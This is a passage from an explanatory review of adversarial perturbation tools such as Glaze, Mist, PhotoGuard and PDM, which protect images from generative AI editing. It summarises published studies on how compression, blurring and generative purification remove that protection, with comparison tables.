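If a flat grey block with the value 120 is saved at the common quality setting of 75, a checkerboard that moves every pixel up or down by three levels disappears. Most of its strength, about 20 units, is in the finest pattern, where values are rounded to the nearest multiple of 50, so it becomes zero. The rest of the checkerboard is also rounded away. Raising every pixel by three levels instead changes the coarsest pattern by 24 units. Values there are rounded to the nearest multiple of 8, so the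 entire change survives.

Resizing has a similar effect, since averaging neighbouring pixels cancels a checkerboard pattern. Methods that hide a perturbation in fine detail are therefore the most vulnerable to mild processing. The broad, gradual changes that SSIM barely penalises survive much better.

Generative purification can remove coarser patterns as well. A generator has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so it tends to keep the content and replace whatever doesn't fit. Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein (2023), in *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing*, argue that some way of recovering the content must always exist, because people still recognise what a protected image shows. This suggests that an invisible perturbation can't be a permanent barrier, though recovery may still be difficult.

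### Copies that owners cannot update

Someone who attacks a finished classifier can usually adapt to the processing its operator has chosen. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that image protection reverses this order, because the owner posts the picture first and anyone who downloads it can choose the processing later.

As with Fawkes, a better version of the tool helps only with new uploads. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that an internet archive may still hold the older file after the artist replaces it.

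### Edits of protected photos

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that saving a PhotoGuard image as a JPEG could undo its protection. In their examples, edits of the compressed photos kept the original subject and followed the prompt. A screenshot can compress a picture in the same way, even when no one intends to remove the protection.

Gaussian blur, rotation and flipping did not restore the edits. If PhotoGuard depended only on the finest detail, blur should have restored them too, though blur also destroys content that the edit needs. The evidence is a few example pictures, so it doesn't show how often compression restores the edits.

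Protection can also fail to stop edits to images that haven't been compressed or purified. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* compared edits of protected and unprotected pictures using two automatic scores for how well the result matches the prompt. For everyday photos protected with PhotoGuard, the edit of the protected version scored at least as well as the edit of the unprotected one in 54% to 68% of cases. When the prompt asked for a famous art style, the share was 68% to 78%. For artworks protected with Mist or Glaze, it was 54% to 57%.

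The researchers attribute the trend to the generator replacing noisy areas more freely, which leaves more room for the prompt. Ordinary random noise produced the same trend, which supports this explanation. But an edit can also match the prompt because it keeps little of the photo. In one test, the photo showed a girl entering a cabin and the prompt was for two cats on a couch. A result with no trace of the girl would score well for matching the prompt, even though PhotoGuard would have partly worked.

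The study covers only direct editing with Stable Diffusion 1.5, not fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that Mist or Glaze helps someone who trains a model on an artist's work.

### People's ratings of imitations after purification

Hönig and colleagues used Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, each at its most protective settings, to protect works by five historical and five contemporary artists. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures per artist, with and without four kinds of processing, and generated pictures for ten prompts.

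Online workers saw each imitation trained on protected art beside one trained on the artist's unprotected work. Five people judged each pair, choosing the better-looking picture in one study and the closer match to the artist's style in another. The table shows how often they chose the imitation from protected art, which would be about 50% of the time if protection had no effect.

| Tool | Question | No processing | Light processing | Strongest generative method |
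|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | Quality | 11.6% | 20.6% | 45.0% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Style | 21.8% | 31.2% | 44.0% |
| Glaze | Quality | 22.2% | 29.6% | 39.4% |
| Glaze | Style | 30.8% | 35.4% | 41.6% |
| Mist | Quality | 9.0% | 21.0% | 42.8% |
| Mist | Style | 19.4% | 35.4% | 44.2% |

Light processing left much of the protection in place, while the strongest generative method removed most of it. That method worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so it did not depend on the generator having been trained on the artist's work.

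Glaze was weaker than expected even before any processing. Hönig and colleagues calculate from the ratings in the original Glaze study that people should have preferred at most 10% of the imitations. They attribute the weaker protection to small differences in how the two teams fine-tuned the generator, which an artist can't control.

Hönig and colleagues also report results for an imitator who tries all four methods and keeps the best picture for each prompt. People then preferred the imitation from protected art 51% to 62% of the time. These figures overstate the imitator's success, because the study used the same votes to select the best picture and to measure how well it did. If four methods each won 40% of votes at random, choosing the one with the most votes would produce about 62%. The results for single methods are better evidence, and still show a slight disadvantage for the imitator.

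Results also varied widely between artists. With Glaze and the strongest method, raters preferred the imitation's quality 12% of the time for one contemporary artist and 54% for another. The first artist's style was hard to imitate even from unprotected work. Most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part, so the raters were not specialists, though they may resemble the people who buy art.

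### Glaze 2.0, Glaze 2.1 and the team's reply

The Glaze team released version 2.0 after the user study had ended, promising better protection for smooth art such as cartoons. Hönig and colleagues tested it at the highest setting on one contemporary artist with a cartoon style. They found that the changes were more visible across the whole picture than in version 1.1.1, but imitations after purification were still almost perfect. Mist's second version also failed to improve protection for the same artist.

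This evidence is much more limited than the main study's because it consists of example pictures from one artist. It also seems to conflict with the statement on the Glaze website that version 2.0 made changes less noticeable on flat art, though the use of the highest setting may explain some of the difference. Even so, the examples show that a more visible perturbation does not necessarily protect better.

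In its reply, the Glaze team confirmed that the strongest method had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. The team argued that purification also removes the artist's own detail, so textured art, faces and high-contrast pictures lose quality along with the perturbation. Smooth, flat styles are more vulnerable, especially anime and cartoons, which generators already reproduce well. Perturbations are also easiest to see on these pictures, so the artists whose protection is easiest to remove must also accept the most visible changes to their work.

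The team first tested its own version of the method. After receiving the researchers' code, the team acknowledged that the code produced better pictures, which weakens the point about lost quality. It also released Glaze 2.1 with short-term changes against the method and reported stronger protection, giving examples but no success rates. *GLEAN* (2024) describes a removal model trained on pictures from version 2.1 and reports promising results against that version.

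The two groups also disagree about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze team compares it to antivirus software, which is useful even though new attacks keep appearing, and expects artists to protect their pictures again when the tool improves. Hönig and colleagues worry that a false sense of security leads artists to post work they would otherwise have kept offline. An artist who has to post a portfolio anyway loses only some image quality if the protection fails, while one who posts because of the tool may lose control of the work.

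### LightShed and general-purpose image models

Anyone can run a public protection tool on their own pictures and study what it changes. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used such examples to train a system that recognises and removes perturbations. It detected 99.98% of images protected with Nightshade and flagged no clean ones. They also report that one model can recognise the output of several tools, and that the method works on Glaze.

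Using more than one tool may not help. Martin and colleagues found that applying Glaze and Nightshade in sequence made the perturbation easier to detect. Detection harms the artist if a company then removes the perturbation and uses the picture, but a company that skips every protected picture does what the artist wanted.

The University of Cambridge, where Foerster works, says Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded almost nine million times in total, and presents the LightShed research as a call for stronger tools. The LightShed team shares its code only on request, for research. But removing protection no longer requires a specialised system. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose image models on six kinds of protection, including Mist and several watermarks. The models weakened or removed all six,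 and did better than LightShed in a user study on Mist.

Newer and larger models generally removed more of the protection. Pleimling and colleagues also tried, in two systems, to build protection designed to withstand their own method, but failed both times. A picture protected against today's image models may therefore lose that protection when better models appear.

VINE, a watermark that uses coarse patterns instead of fine ones, held up best against the image models. A detector still found it in 87.8% of pictures after purification, although a separate weakness made it easy to defeat by other means. Its average LPIPS was only 0.007, but it left visible traces in part of the picture, so a low average again didn't rule out local damage. VINE's survival doesn't show that coarse protective perturbations would work as well, because a watermark only has to remain readable to its own detector,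 while a protective perturbation has to disrupt someone else's model.

### AntiPure attacks the purifier

*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents AntiPure, a method that targets the purifying model itself, so that purification damages the picture and the imitator trains on the damaged version. One part of AntiPure's loss increases fine detail in the purifier's output. Another makes the purifier respond similarly at different stages of noise removal, which keeps it from making the right corrections.

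The table compares AntiPure with four earlier tools under the same L-infinity bound. Face similarity comes from models fine-tuned with DreamBooth on purified photos, and lower values mean stronger protection. The LPIPS columns compare the protected photos with the originals, using two networks.

| Tool | CelebA-HQ, face similarity | LPIPS, AlexNet | LPIPS, VGG | VGGFace2, face similarity | LPIPS, AlexNet | LPIPS, VGG |
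|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.656 | 0.202 | 0.306 | 0.592 | 0.234 | 0.392 |
| Mist | 0.669 | 0.147 | 0.276 | 0.594 | 0.221 | 0.522 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.642 | 0.202 | 0.332 | 0.594 | 0.273 | 0.405 |
| SimAC | 0.673 | 0.175 | 0.305 | 0.605 | 0.215 | 0.412 |
| AntiPure | 0.611 | 0.139 | 0.284 | 0.548 | 0.176 | 0.388 |

AntiPure has the strongest protection on both datasets and the lowest LPIPS in three of the four columns, with Mist slightly lower on CelebA-HQ with VGG. On VGGFace2, Mist's LPIPS is moderate with AlexNet but by far the highest with VGG, so which tool seems least visible can depend on the network used to compute LPIPS.

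The protection is modest. Without any perturbation or purification, face similarity on CelebA-HQ was 0.694, so AntiPure lowered it by only 0.083. Purification alone may have caused some of that drop. The comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include unprotected photos that went through the purifier. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that AntiPure may not hide who the person is, and aim instead for pictures that people can recognise as fake, though they did not test this with observers.

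AntiPure also assumes that the owner knows the purifier. Its protection grew as purification became heavier, with face similarity falling from 0.636 to 0.599, while Anti-DreamBooth's protection weakened, with similarity rising from 0.602 to 0.639. Anti-DreamBooth therefore protected better under the lightest purification tested. Yang and colleagues attribute AntiPure's weaker results on CelebA-HQ partly to JPEG compression, which is plausible because AntiPure relies on fine detail.

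### PDM under light and generative processing

PDM, the perturbation generator from Park and colleagues, is trained to withstand light processing. Its training randomly compresses, resizes or adds noise to the protected picture before scoring it, so PDM learns patterns that still work afterwards. These training steps add no computation when someone protects a photo.

Park and colleagues then processed protected photos of ten people before fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them. The table shows identity scores, where lower scores mean stronger protection. All the tools used the same pixel bound.

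| Processing | No protection | PhotoGuard | Anti-DreamBooth | MetaCloak | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.172 | 0.308 | 0.321 | 0.070 |
| JPEG compression | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.399 | 0.338 | 0.123 |
| WebP compression | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.420 | 0.404 | 0.221 |
| Blur | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.379 | 0.323 | 0.165 |
| Generative, method 1 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.409 | 0.413 | 0.411 |
| Generative, method 2 | 0.389 | 0.410 | 0.430 | 0.376 | 0.373 |

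PhotoGuard was the strongest of the earlier tools on unprocessed photos, but JPEG compression removed almost all of its protection. MetaCloak, which also optimises for image transformations, kept most of its effect under JPEG and blur, though that effect was smaller to begin with. PDM remained clearly ahead under every kind of light processing, including WebP and blur, which were not part of its training. When PDM was trained without simulated processing, its score after JPEG compression was 0.209 instead of 0.123.

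Artworks were harder to protect. PDM reduced style similarity by 65% before compression but by only 30% after JPEG compression, compared with unprotected pictures processed the same way. Generative purification removed nearly all protection on both faces and artworks. The small differences in the last two rows mean little, since even the unprotected score varied from 0.389 to 0.437 across the tests.

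Park and colleagues suggest adding generative purifiers to PDM's training, which would take too much computation for tools that optimise each picture separately. It is not yet known whether the resulting protection would survive.

### What extra visibility buys

A larger perturbation budget can preserve some of the effect after light processing, as the RAID tests on image detectors showed, but the perturbation's design matters at least as much. On Park and colleagues' face photos, PhotoGuard, MetaCloak and PDM had similar average LPIPS scores, between 0.22 and 0.25. After JPEG compression, they lowered the identity score by about 3%, 20% and 71%, respectively. For photos that a website will compress, it therefore makes sense to check a tool's results after compression before accepting more visible changes. The test did not include PDM's less visible version, so it is unclear how much protection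 would survive at a lower LPIPS.

The evidence gives little reason to accept more visible grain or blotches as protection against generative purification. Hönig and colleagues ran the tools they studied at their most protective settings, and the more visible changes in Glaze 2.0 did not stop the imitations they tried. A stronger perturbation might survive if the generator treated it as part of the picture, such as a different brushstroke or facial feature, but the owner would then be posting a noticeably different picture.
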